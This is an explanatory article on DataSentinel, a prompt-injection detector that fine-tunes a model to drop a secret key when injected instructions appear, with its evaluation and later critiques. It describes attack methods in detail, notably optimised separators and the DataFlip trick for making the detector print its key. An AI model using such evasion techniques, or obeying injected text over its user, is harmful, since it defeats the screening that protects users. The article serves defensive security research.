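# DataSentinel: detecting prompt injection with a language model trained against adaptive attacks

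## Prompt injection and known-answer detection

DataSentinel is a method for detecting prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in material that a language model will read, so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the intended one. Yupei Liu and Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University, Yuqi Jia and Neil Gong of Duke University, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025. Before an application processes a document, a second language model is told to repeat a random string and ignore the document that follows. If the string is missing from the output, something in the document probably kept the model from following its instruction, and DataSentinel treats the document as an attack.

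*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) takes the test from an older method called known-answer detection. It fine-tunes the second model (trains it further on examples made for the purpose) to make the test harder for attackers to evade.

### How the attack works

When a user asks an AI tool to summarise a web page, the tool joins the page's text to the user's request and sends both to a language model. If the page's owner has included a passage telling the model to do something else, the model may well comply. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports a recent case in which a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to summarise a page, and the agent ran the attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed.

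These applications are vulnerable because they give the language model instructions and data as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks where the instructions stop. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison compared the attack to SQL injection, a long-known flaw in database software. A program with this flaw inserts a user's text into a database command, so a user who types something written like a command can get the database to execute it.

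Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners can plant instructions in a page, and so can anyone who contributes content to it. They add that earlier research had mostly shown such attacks in controlled settings, which left their real prevalence unclear. Researchers at Google and at the security firm Forcepoint have since both found real cases on live pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's team worked from a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month and concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums.

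Most of the vocabulary used here comes from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2024), which shares four of its five authors with DataSentinel. It splits every task into an instruction and data. The *target task* is the one the application is meant to do, with an instruction s_t ("summarise this page") and data x_t (the page). The application joins the two and passes them to the *backend model* f, the language model that does its work, so the user gets back f(s_t || x_t), where || means joining texts end to end. The *injected task* is the one the attacker wants done, with its own instruction s_e and data x_e. A prompt injection attack changes x_t so that the backend model accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. Data is *contaminated* if it contains an injected prompt and *clean*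 otherwise. The attacker often leaves the original text in place and adds a *separator* followed by the injected prompt. The separator is linking text meant to make the model more likely to switch tasks.

This definition allows the injected task to be anything, which makes success easy to measure. A researcher can give the model the injected task directly, then give it the contaminated data, and compare the two responses. Liu and colleagues did this in the 2023 benchmark for ten models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and for all 49 pairings of seven common language tasks. With no defence in place, the strongest of their five attacks produced an average match of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bigger models tended to be easier to redirect (the correlation between size and the match was 0.64), and they suspected this was because bigger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.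 The sample was small and the models date from 2023, but this possible explanation matters because known-answer detection depends on how readily a model follows the wrong instruction.

A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of clean data that it flags as contaminated, and its *false negative rate* is the share of contaminated data that it passes as clean. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero but is useless. The false positive rate matters more when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand is contaminated, a detector that flags 1% of clean documents will raise about ten false alarms for every real attack that reaches it.

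### The threat model

In DataSentinel's threat model, the attacker wants the backend model f to carry out an injected task of the attacker's choosing. To reach f, the contaminated data must first get past the *detection model* g, a separate language model that screens data before f reads it. The attack fails if g detects the contaminated data or if f still performs its intended task.

The attacker can change the data freely, which is a natural assumption when the attacker owns the web page or wrote the CV. In the 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not change the target instruction, which the user or the application supplies, or the backend model.

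The 2023 benchmark assumed an attacker who knew that the application used a language model but knew nothing about its internals. DataSentinel assumes an attacker with white-box access to both f and g, meaning access to the models' parameters as well as their outputs. This attacker can test drafts on private copies of both models, or use the parameters to calculate which changes to a text would help. The attacker also knows the template of the *detection instruction*, which is the order to repeat a random string while ignoring the text that follows. Only the string itself, the *secret key* k, is hidden from the attacker.

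These assumptions deliberately favour the attacker because, as the 2023 paper notes, a defence is more useful if it holds against attackers who know more. They are also plausible, since anyone can download an open-weight model and DataSentinel's own code is public. The key has to stay secret because the detector checks only whether it appears in the output. An attacker who knew the key could try to make the model output it, whatever else the model had been induced to do.

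The defender, who may be the application's developer or a third party, does not change the target instruction or the backend model. The method can therefore be used with a commercial model whose parameters the defender cannot see or change, but it requires an extra model call for each piece of data.

### What detection does and does not cover

Detection leaves the backend model alone, unlike prevention, the other main kind of defence. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating prompt injection, distinguishes the two as most of the field does. A *prevention-based* defence tries to make sure that the backend model still performs the target task when the data contains an injected prompt, while a *detection-based* defence tries to determine whether the data contains one.

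Prevention lets the user get an answer even when the data contains an injected prompt, but in the 2023 tests it often harmed performance on clean data or gave little protection. Having the model paraphrase all incoming data, to scramble any injected prompt, weakened the attacks but lowered GPT-4's average score on the target tasks by 0.14 when the data was clean. On grammar correction, where the exact wording matters, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.01. Marking off the data with delimiters, so that the model would treat it as data, barely protected summarisation, where the match with the injected task was 0.84, compared with 0.88 with no defence.

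A detector does not damage the data it passes, but once it flags a document, the application has nothing safe to work on and the user gets no summary. Liu and colleagues called this a form of denial of service and noted that the literature offered no way to recover the clean data afterwards. An attacker who only wants to stop an AI tool from processing a document may therefore succeed even when the attack is detected.

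Prompt injection also differs from an older kind of attack on machine learning systems, the adversarial example, in which someone alters an input so that the model still does the user's task but gets the answer wrong. For example, a spammer might reword a message until a spam filter misclassifies it. A spammer who uses prompt injection gets the model to do something else, such as classify a different, harmless message that the spammer has supplied. The filter may print "not spam" in both cases, so the output alone won't always distinguish the two attacks. A detector that looks for signs of a model leaving its task won't catch an adversarial example, because the model is still doing that task.

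Jailbreaking aims to get a model to perform a task that it would otherwise refuse as unsafe. An injected task can be innocent in itself, and the harm comes from the model performing the attacker's task instead of the user's.

### Known-answer detection

People proposed using AI to detect prompt injection almost as soon as the attack had a name. In 2022, Willison discussed detecting it with further prompts to a model, and why that would be hard. The most direct method is to show a model the data and ask whether it is safe to let through. When Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, it caught every contaminated sample from their strongest attack, but it also flagged between 15% and 93% of the clean data, depending on the task.

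Other detectors failed in the opposite direction, by missing attacks. One measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is under a language model, on the theory that an injected prompt would make the data more improbable. But injected prompts are usually fluent English, and the plain form of this detector missed every attack on four of the seven target tasks. Another detector let the backend model answer, then checked whether the response was valid for the target task. This works tolerably for a spam filter, which should output only one of two labels. It missed every attack when the target task was summarisation or grammar correction, because almost any text could pass for a valid response.

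Known-answer detection makes use of this last failure. Under a prompt injection attack, the model stops following the instruction that came before the data. An application could catch every attack by detecting this, but for most real tasks it has no correct answer in advance to compare with the model's output. So the method replaces the real instruction with one whose answer the defender already knows, and checks whether the model still follows it.

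The idea goes back to Yohei Nakajima, who described it in a post on Twitter in 2022. Liu and colleagues gave it a formal statement and a name. Their detection instruction told the model to repeat the secret key once while ignoring the text after it, and their keys were seven random characters. Write s_d for the detection instruction with the key filled in, and x for the data under test. The rule is then:

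x is contaminated if k does not appear in g(s_d || x), and clean if it does.

The rule requires only that the key appear somewhere in the output, so a model that adds a polite sentence around it still passes. The key is chosen at random. A key of seven letters, for example, has about eight billion possible values, so an ordinary document is unlikely to contain it by accident and an attacker is unlikely to guess it.

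As an invented example, suppose that the application's target task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and that the key is QXVRTBM. The detector sends g an instruction to repeat QXVRTBM and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the review. If the review is clean, it contains no instruction that conflicts with this one, so g prints QXVRTBM. The detector finds the key and passes the review to the backend model, which labels it using the application's real instruction.

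Now suppose that someone has added an injected prompt to the same review, asking for an unrelated task. The detection model again receives the instruction to repeat the key, followed by the review, which now contains a second instruction. If the model follows the second instruction, it prints the answer to the attacker's task. Because the output doesn't contain QXVRTBM, the detector flags the review, and the backend model never receives it.

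The detector gives the data to a model and checks whether the model still prints the key. It doesn't judge whether the text looks malicious, and it needs no list of known attacks. The result is informative only if the detection model is vulnerable to the same attacks as the backend model. A model that could ignore every instruction in its data would be ideal as a backend model but useless for detection, since it would print the key whether or not the data contained an attack.

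In the DataSentinel paper, Liu and colleagues identified two weaknesses in known-answer detection. The first was that nobody had trained the detection model for this task. The method used a general-purpose model (GPT-4 in the 2023 tests) trained to be a helpful assistant. How such a model resolves a conflict between the detection instruction and an injected one is more or less an accident of that training. It may repeat the key despite an injected instruction, so the detector passes an attack as clean. It could also fail to repeat the key because of something harmless in a clean document, and the detector would raise a false alarm.

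The 2023 results showed that the first of these errors occurs in practice. Known-answer detection was the best of the five detectors against the strongest attack, but it missed a large share of some simpler attacks, particularly when the target task was grammar correction. Many of the samples it missed also redirected the backend model. GPT-4 served as both the detector and the backend model in these tests, so the same model could resist an injected prompt when told to repeat a key but follow it when told to correct grammar.

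The second weakness was that the design did not account for *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. All five attacks in the 2023 benchmark were fixed recipes, and none targeted the detector. Only one wording of the detection instruction had been tried, and both better wordings and adaptive attacks were left to future work. The samples that evaded detection did so by chance, but an attacker with copies of both models could search for data that leaves g repeating its key while f does the attacker's task. DataSentinel keeps the same detection rule and trains the detection model against an opponent that searches for such data.

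## How DataSentinel trains its detection model

For DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the detection model g to be more vulnerable to injected text than an ordinary model, because known-answer detection depends on that vulnerability. Developers who fine-tune models against prompt injection normally do the opposite and train them to ignore instructions hidden in their data.

This is acceptable only because g is used solely for detection. It doesn't answer the user or call any tools, and training g doesn't change the backend model f.

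Training has to make the detection model g leave out its key when the data contains an injected prompt, but still output it when the data is clean. Clean data is full of imperatives, such as "preheat the oven" in a recipe or "wait until it's on television" in a film review. If g left out its key every time it read one, it would flag a large share of ordinary documents.

The paper's reviewers were concerned about what happens as language models get better at following instructions. If newer models learn to distinguish a user's instructions from instructions in the data, they will be worse starting points for the detection model g. A defender could keep using an older model for g, since it need not be related to the backend model f. But a new backend model might then be able to interpret some injected prompts that an old detection model cannot.

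### The objective

Training uses a loss, written ℓ(output, target), to measure how far a model is from producing a desired output. The loss is small when the model gives the target text a high probability. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, a target with probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

The attacker in training is a search algorithm. It works on contaminated data of the form

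x_c = x_t || z || s_e || x_e

that is, the original data, a separator, the injected instruction and the injected data. The algorithm can change only the separator z. It looks for a z that makes g print the key despite the injected prompt, which means making ℓ(g(s_d || x_c), k) small.

That aim alone would allow a worthless attack. A separator that persuaded every model to disregard the rest of the document would get past the detector, but f would disregard the injected prompt too. So the simulated attacker also tries to make f complete the injected task. If y_e is the response that completes it, the attacker's combined loss is

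ℓ(g(s_d || x_c), k) + α · ℓ(f(s_t || x_c), y_e)

and the weight α sets how much the effect on f counts relative to evading g.

The defender can change only g. On contaminated data the defender wants the key to be absent, so the same loss ℓ(g(s_d || x_c), k) should be large. On clean data the key should be present, so ℓ(g(s_d || x_t), k) should be small. The defender therefore minimises

−ℓ(g(s_d || x_c), k) + β · ℓ(g(s_d || x_t), k)

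The weight β controls how heavily false positives count relative to false negatives. If β were zero, g could fully meet its training objective by never printing a key, and the detector would then flag every document.

Putting the two sides together gives the full minimax problem, summed over the training examples:

min_g max_z Σ [ −ℓ(g(s_d || x_c), k) − α · ℓ(f(s_t || x_c), y_e) + β · ℓ(g(s_d || x_t), k) ]

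The attacker's losses carry minus signs here because the attacker is now maximising the same quantity that the defender is minimising, which makes this a game. They compete directly only over the first term, since the choice of g has no effect on the α term and the choice of z has no effect on the β term. The maximum sits inside the minimum, so the attacker responds to whatever g the defender has chosen, and the defender has to choose the g that does best against the attacker's strongest response.

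The structure comes from research on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out adversarial training as an inner maximisation over altered images and an outer minimisation over the model's parameters. In practice, this means finding the most damaging input and training on it like ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for continuously differentiable functions, because the gradient at a true maximum of the inner problem also shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. The guarantee depends on finding that maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can send the outer update in the wrong direction, although people usually stop the inner search early.

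The simulated attacker knows the secret key k during training because it needs k to compute its loss. In DataSentinel's threat model, a real attacker doesn't know the key and would have to search with made-up keys, hoping that the result also worked with the real one. Training against a better-informed attacker errs on the side of caution. But the simulated attacker is weaker in another way, because it can change very little of the text, while the attacker in the threat model can rewrite the whole document.

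### One round of training

No one can solve the inner problem exactly, because z can be any string of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads). So DataSentinel alternates between solving the two problems approximately.

The algorithm starts each round by pairing each target task with a sampled injected task. It then holds both models fixed and searches for a separator that makes g more likely to output the key and f more likely to complete the injected task. The search uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that looks for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to produce a chosen output. The algorithm inserts the same separator into every pair in the round.

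Then the separator stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts g's parameters on contaminated and clean examples together to lower the defender's loss. In the next round, the search starts again against the updated g.

Sharing one separator across examples saves a lot of computation. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, estimate that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about one GPU-minute per sample. At that rate, attacking 500 examples separately in each of three rounds would take 25 GPU-hours, not counting the time to train g. Attacks that alter the numbers representing tokens inside the model need less computation, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) reports that they are 299 times more efficient than searching for tokens. But Chen and colleagues tried such attacks in training against prompt injection and did not find them effective.

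Liu and colleagues conceded that sharing a separator may make the attack weaker. A separator that has to work on every pair can't be tailored to any one document. Over three rounds, g also trains against only three optimised separators. The search never rewords the injected instruction or moves it within the document, though a real attacker could do both.

An earlier experiment on images shows how large this gap can be. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers in a two-player game where the attacker added the same pattern of noise to every image. This took only twice as much computation as ordinary training. Their best classifier was right on 91.8% of test images when they attacked it with a new shared pattern. When they tailored the noise to each image, a network trained the same way was right on 17.21%, and one trained with a different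 update rule was right on 2.57%.

The comparison with DataSentinel is loose, because the image classifier had to learn to ignore the noise, whereas g has to react to the instruction that follows the separator. That instruction is present whichever separator the attacker uses. If g learns to react to the instruction itself, it could catch attacks with separators that weren't in its training data, but it probably won't if it instead learns to recognize three separators and a standard layout. The training objective doesn't determine which of these g will learn.

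### Settings and cost

Liu and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, as the detection model, and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the backend model. The training data consisted of 500 summarisation examples from Gigaword, a collection of news text. Three rounds of training took about three hours on one GPU and cost about $0.90, which the defender pays only once.

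The α term requires a backend model to attack, and a gradient-based search requires that model's parameters. A defender whose application runs on a closed commercial model would have to train with an open model instead. The simulated attacks would then work on the substitute, but might not be the ones that work best on the real backend.

Training takes little compute partly because the simulated attacker does little searching. GCG ran for only 10 steps per round by default, although Liu and colleagues tested this setting and described the results as stable only above 100. Stopping the search this early can mislead the outer update. They also trained a version of g with no adversary, which gives some indication of how much the search contributes.

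The method in *SecPO* searches more thoroughly than DataSentinel's but takes far more compute. Chen and colleagues made 240 attempts to find a strong injection for each of about 19,000 training samples. Training an eight-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, nearly a hundred times DataSentinel's three. Their task was harder in one way, because the model they trained does the application's work and had to learn to resist injected prompts without getting worse at everything else, while g only has to repeat a string or fail to.

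The detector takes little compute to train, which makes it easy to adapt. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *PromptLocate*, a later project by largely the same group, to find which part of a contaminated document holds the injected prompt. DataSentinel had learned from whole documents and often missed contaminated fragments, so they added 500 clean and 500 contaminated fragments to the training data and fine-tuned Mistral-7B again with the same alternating procedure. They made each contaminated fragment by joining the opening of a clean text to the opening of an injected prompt, so that g also learned from instructions that break off partway.

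### What the loss rewards

The term for contaminated data is a cross-entropy that can grow without limit, so g can always improve its score by making the key less probable. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the term but makes almost no difference to the detector's decision. Shafahi and colleagues had the same problem on the attacker's side, where a single badly misclassified image could dominate the average, so they capped the loss on each image. The 2024 work on continuous attacks used cut-off values for a similar reason. DataSentinel's formula has no cap, and its main restraint is the β term, which penalizes g for any loss of reliability on clean documents.

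The loss also differs slightly from the detection rule, because it scores the key as g's response, while the rule only requires the key to appear somewhere in the output. If g printed other text before the key, the loss could be high, as the defender intends for contaminated data, but the detector would still classify the document as clean.

On contaminated data, the loss rewards g for giving the key a low probability but doesn't specify what g should print instead. It could carry out the injected task, refuse, summarise the document or print nonsense, and still score well. The injected task's correct response, y_e, appears only in the α term, which concerns f, so the loss doesn't directly reward g for obeying the attacker.

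Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*. They argue that the fine-tuning teaches g to prioritize injected instructions over the detection instruction, which makes it more likely to do what injected text tells it. The formula alone can't establish that g learns this, but the claim is plausible because a language model can already follow instructions, and following the injected one is an easy way to print something other than the key. If they are right, the training also gives an attacker more influence over g's output, which is the basis of their objection to the method.

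## The authors' tests and the comparison with known-answer detection

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on the seven language tasks from their 2023 benchmark. In five of these, the model assigns a label: whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another, whether a film review is positive, whether a post is hateful and whether a message is spam. The other two are grammar correction and summarisation. Any of the seven can be the target task or the injected task, which gives 49 pairs. The researchers applied nine existing attacks to these pairs to produce 35,700 contaminated samples, and compared DataSentinel with six other detectors, including known-answer detection.

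The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the texts are short, because the benchmark draws on sources such as text messages, sentences from film reviews and the openings of news stories. DataSentinel's clean training examples came from the same news collection as the summarisation task. For the other six tasks, the detection model g had to classify kinds of text that were not among those examples.

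### Results on existing attacks

DataSentinel's false positive rate, the share of clean texts it flagged, was between 0.00 and 0.01, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues report that its false negative rate, the share of attacks it missed, was at most 0.07, although the rates they tabulate for existing attacks are all 0.02 or lower. Known-answer detection, the older method, had a false positive rate of 0.01 to 0.10 and a false negative rate of up to 0.21.

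Known-answer detection produced a different pattern of errors in the 2023 benchmark, where Liu and colleagues ran it on GPT-4. It raised no false alarms on six of the seven tasks and flagged 7% of clean texts on the seventh, hate detection. But it missed 86% of samples from one simple attack when the target task was grammar correction. The method's error rates depend on the model that runs it and the attacks tested. In the DataSentinel paper, Liu and colleagues don't name the model they used for known-answer detection, so it is hard to tell how much of DataSentinel's advantage comes from the training and how much from the choice of model.

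DataSentinel is also not the only detector with near-perfect scores on these seven tasks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested Attention Tracker, which looks for a shift in a model's attention from the target instruction to an injected one. All five of DataSentinel's authors worked on this paper too, though it doesn't test DataSentinel. Attention Tracker made no errors on the same seven tasks against the strongest of the hand-written attacks, but it missed 69% of contaminated samples on multiple-choice exam questions. DataSentinel has had trouble with unfamiliar data as well. On long documents, *LongPIBench* (2026) measured false positive rates of 0.77 to 1.00, and *PIShield* (2025) also reports extremely high ones.

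### Why false alarms matter so much

PromptGuard, one of the six rivals, caught every attack. Meta released it as a ready-made filter for text entering a language model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a small classifier with 86 million parameters that generalises well to new kinds of data. In the DataSentinel tests, however, it also flagged between 60% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task, and where it flagged all of them, its output could not distinguish clean texts from attacks.

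Jia and colleagues got a similar result for PromptGuard on the seven tasks, with a false positive rate of 0.89 and no missed attacks. They also calculated its AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks contaminated texts above clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.92, so PromptGuard usually scored contaminated texts higher than clean ones, but its threshold for flagging a text was too low. A developer could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but PromptGuard would then miss some attacks. Meta has since replaced this version with *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which drops the separate label for injections and classifies texts only as benign or malicious.

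In the worst case, DataSentinel has a false positive rate of 0.01, against 0.10 for known-answer detection. This difference has a large effect if most inputs are clean. Suppose an application processes 10,000 inputs, 100 of them contaminated. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.10 will flag 990 of the 9,900 clean inputs, so even if it catches all 100 attacks, fewer than one alarm in ten will be real. At a rate of 0.01, it will raise 99 false alarms, and about half of its alarms will be real. PromptGuard would raise 5,940 false alarms even at 0.60, its lowest rate in the DataSentinel tests.

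Whether 99 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged input. A person could review 200 alarms, but an application that refuses to process flagged documents would reject 99 legitimate ones.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter standard in *PromptShield*. They argue that clean traffic often greatly outnumbers attacks, especially for a company that screens every request to its model, including ordinary chatbot conversations. They therefore compared detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would give about ten false alarms in the example above. At that rate, their detector caught 65% of the attacks in their benchmark and PromptGuard caught 9%. The DataSentinel results are rounded too coarsely to compare with this standard, because a false positive rate that rounds to 0.00 could still mean up to 49 false alarms in 10,000 clean inputs.

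A classifier that scores each text lets its user choose a stricter or looser threshold for each application. DataSentinel has no threshold to adjust, because its rule checks only whether the key appears in the output. The weight β, used in training, mainly determines the balance between false alarms and missed attacks, so a developer who wanted fewer false alarms would probably have to retrain g.

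### Results on adaptive attacks

None of the nine existing attacks was designed to evade DataSentinel, so Liu and colleagues added three adaptive attacks, meant to make the backend model f carry out the injected task while g still prints its key. In the optimised version, the attacker has white-box access to both models and uses their parameters to search for text that does both. The injected task was always sentiment analysis, paired with each of the seven target tasks.

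Under the optimised attack, known-answer detection missed between 18% and 93% of contaminated samples, depending on the target task. DataSentinel missed at most 6% on six of the seven target tasks. On the seventh, where the target task was also sentiment analysis, it missed 87%.

Liu and colleagues ran the same attack on a version of g that they had fine-tuned without an adversary. This version missed between 16% and 96% of attacks, so it was about as easy to evade as known-answer detection. This is the paper's best evidence for the minimax training. The improvement evidently came from training against a simulated attacker rather than from fine-tuning alone, even though that attacker searched for only a few steps and used one separator per round.

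The optimised attack has much the same two aims as the simulated attacker that g was trained against, so the comparison shows less about attackers who work differently.

Even a 6% miss rate is a risk when an attacker can keep trying, because only one document needs to get through. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of evading detection, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 46% of the time.

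### When the target and injected tasks are the same

Liu and colleagues explain the 87% failure by comparing it to an adversarial example. If an attacker wants a negative film review labelled positive, an optimised separator might make f misclassify the review itself, without f following the injected instruction. The attack then doesn't depend on the kind of distraction that g is meant to detect.

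This removes a constraint that normally protects DataSentinel. The attacker no longer has to find text that diverts one model from its task but not the other, because f can ignore the injected prompt and still output the answer the attacker wants.

In such a case, the user gets a wrong label from a document that the detector passed as clean. That is a problem for the user even if, as one could reasonably argue, the case falls outside the definition of prompt injection and no prompt injection detector should have to catch it. Attackers also have reasons to want a wrong label. In the 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues gave the example of someone who wants a spam post classified as not spam, and they chose their test data accordingly.

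Sentiment analysis was the only injected task, so just one of the seven pairs in the adaptive test had matching tasks. The results therefore don't show whether DataSentinel would fail as badly on spam or hate detection, though Liu and colleagues' explanation would apply to both. It applies less clearly to summarisation, where the attacker usually wants a particular text in the output and would have trouble getting it without an instruction.

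### How strong the optimised attack was

The attacker in this test had full access to both models, which is more than many real attackers would have. The test was otherwise undemanding, because the search ran for 50 steps and the only injected task asked for a single label. In the month that the DataSentinel paper appeared at its conference, Jia and colleagues criticised tests of other defences for using too few injected prompts. They argue that researchers should make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt attacks to their own defence, using a wide range of target and injected prompts. DataSentinel's tests on existing attacks cover such a range, with all 49 pairs, but its adaptive test does not.

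Jia and colleagues supported their criticism with tests of StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of fine-tuning a model to ignore instructions in its data. The developers of these methods had reported that optimised attacks almost never succeeded, but had relied mainly on one injected prompt, which asked the model to print a fixed phrase. When Jia and colleagues used varied injected prompts from the seven tasks, an optimised attack on the StruQ model scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 in the original tests. For SecAlign, the score rose from 0 to 0.24.

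An attack's success also depends on how much of the text the attacker may change. Jia and colleagues attacked Attention Tracker with a search that, like the attack on DataSentinel, aimed both to evade the detector and to get the model to do the injected task. When the search could change only the separator, 66% of contaminated samples on the seven tasks got past the detector. That rose to 96% when it could also reword the injected instruction, probably because the altered text no longer contained anything that looked like a clear instruction. These figures don't carry over to DataSentinel, which works differently and was trained against an adversary. But they show that a detector with no errors on existing attacks can fail almost completely against an attack designed for it, and that testing with a restricted attack can understate how vulnerable a detector is.

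The attack on DataSentinel also had a harder goal than necessary. It was meant to make g output exactly the key, although the detector passes any output that contains the key. Other teams later built stronger attacks.

### Training steps, other models and cost

Liu and colleagues got consistently good results with more than 100 search steps per training round, but the default is 10. A developer who retrains the detector with the default may not get one as good as the published results suggest.

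The search could be ten times as long and training would still cost no more than about $9. I see little reason to economise on the search for a detector that may screen thousands of documents a day.

The trained detector also worked with backend models other than the one used in training. For existing attacks this is not very surprising, because g screens a document without using f, so neither the false positive rate nor the detection of a fixed set of contaminated texts depends on the backend. The choice of f matters when an attacker optimises a text for it, since a different backend may respond to separators that were absent from g's training.

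Liu and colleagues measured the time per query and tried a detection model with about one billion parameters, a seventh of the usual size. Speed matters because the application can't safely pass a document to f until g has checked it. For clean data, g outputs only a short key, so most of the computation goes into processing the document. A smaller model does this faster, but it must still be capable enough for an injected instruction to distract it. PromptGuard is less than a tenth the size of the one-billion-parameter model and outputs only a label.

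The last test addressed the reviewers' worry that newer models will resist injected prompts and so make poor detectors. Liu and colleagues used models trained with StruQ and SecAlign as detection models. This is a sensible test, but it can answer the worry only in part, because these models are only partly resistant. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the strongest hand-written attack scored 0.03 against StruQ and 0.06 against SecAlign, compared with 0.52 against the same model without either defence, but optimised attacks still did far better. A detector built on such a model therefore starts with some vulnerability that training can increase.

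## Later tests with stronger attacks and other kinds of data

In July 2025, two months after DataSentinel was presented at a conference, Choudhary and colleagues published an attack that evaded it in most of their tests without using a search algorithm or having access to either model's parameters. They blame the design of known-answer detection and argue that better training can't fix the problem. Other researchers have since defeated the detector with automated searches, and several teams have found that it performs poorly on text unlike the short passages in its original tests.

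### The structural objection

Checking g's output for the key is a sound test only if following the detection instruction is the only way g can produce the key. Choudhary and colleagues agree that an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a random key. But the key has to be in g's prompt for g to repeat it, and the attacker's text goes into the same prompt. An injected instruction can therefore tell g to output the key even though the attacker doesn't know it.

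The detector also relies on g following injected instructions, which normally keeps the key out of the output. But an attacker can choose a task whose correct answer is the key, so g can follow the injected instructions and still output the key.

The same text also has to make the backend model f do something harmful. The attack, which Choudhary and colleagues named DataFlip, does this by telling the model to return the key if the text follows a detection instruction, and to do the injected task if it follows anything else. The attacker can write this condition because, under the threat model, the attacker knows the detection instruction's template.

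Choudhary and colleagues express the detector's false negative rate as a sum:

false negative rate = ε₁ + ε₂ · I

Here ε₁ is the probability that g ignores the injected instruction and follows the detection instruction, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injected instruction. The indicator I is 1 if following the injected instruction produces the key and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary attack, I is 0, so the detector misses the attack only when g ignores the injected instruction. For DataFlip, I is 1, so the rate is ε₁ + ε₂.

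DataFlip therefore evades detection whether g ignores it or follows it. The detector can catch it only if g fails to do either correctly, for example by misreading the condition and starting on the attacker's task. DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁, which is why it works so well against ordinary attacks. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the training also raises ε₂, which offsets the gain.

### How well the attack worked

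Choudhary and colleagues used the fine-tuned detection model g released with DataSentinel, along with its original detection instruction. They first checked that g was obeying the injected text. Using 500 random keys, they injected an instruction to print the key followed by an extra word that the detection instruction doesn't mention. In 94.8% of trials g printed both, so it was almost certainly following the attacker's instruction when it printed the key.

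The main test covered the seven tasks from DataSentinel's own evaluation, with 600 contaminated samples for each injected task. The detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of the samples for six of the injected tasks, and 53.5% for summarisation, which Choudhary and colleagues note was the task used in its training. Their description of the summarisation result as hardly better than chance is too harsh, because the detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts in the same experiments, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half.

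The text that evaded the detector often worked on the backend model too. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the backend and sentiment analysis as the injected task, the attack scored 88.8% with the detector in place, compared with 96.0% when the researchers gave the model the task directly. With GPT-4.1, the attack scored 59.8%. For summarisation, where the detector did better, the attack scored no higher than 14.4% on any backend.

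The contaminated samples left out the original document and contained only the attacker's text, which favoured the attacker. The threat model allows this, but a person who opened such a document would be more likely to notice something wrong.

Choudhary and colleagues say DataFlip is structured like hand-written attacks in the DataSentinel paper, which the detector had caught almost every time. If so, changing the wording was enough to make the detector fail almost completely.

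### Did the training make things worse?

Choudhary and colleagues also ran DataFlip against the underlying Mistral-7B model without DataSentinel's training. The base model missed 4.5% to 11.7% of the samples, depending on the injected task, while the fine-tuned model missed 46.5% to 98.7%. They conclude that the training made the detector much more vulnerable to this attack.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the untrained model also flagged between 79% and 100% of clean texts. Its low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that it can tell attacks from clean text. For duplicate-sentence detection, it flagged every clean text but only 88% of the attacks.

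These false positive rates also conflict with the DataSentinel paper, where known-answer detection without the special training flagged 1% to 10% of clean texts. The two teams may have used different models. Choudhary and colleagues list the plain version of Mistral-7B, which was trained to continue text rather than follow instructions. Such a model might often fail to repeat a key even on clean text. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran known-answer detection on the instruction-following version and got the opposite result, flagging 0.1% of clean texts from web pages and missing every attack.

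The fine-tuned detector is easy to evade, but nobody has shown that the fine-tuning causes this. A fair test would need a model without the fine-tuning that still reliably repeats its key on clean data. Fine-tuning is still a plausible cause, because g followed the attacker's instruction so consistently in the 500-key experiment.

### Possible repairs

Choudhary and colleagues expect that adding attacks like DataFlip to the training data would stop particular wordings but not the attack in general, because an attacker can express the same condition in endless ways. It would also train g to do conflicting things, since g would have to obey injected instructions, so that ordinary attacks displaced the key, but disobey any whose answer was the key.

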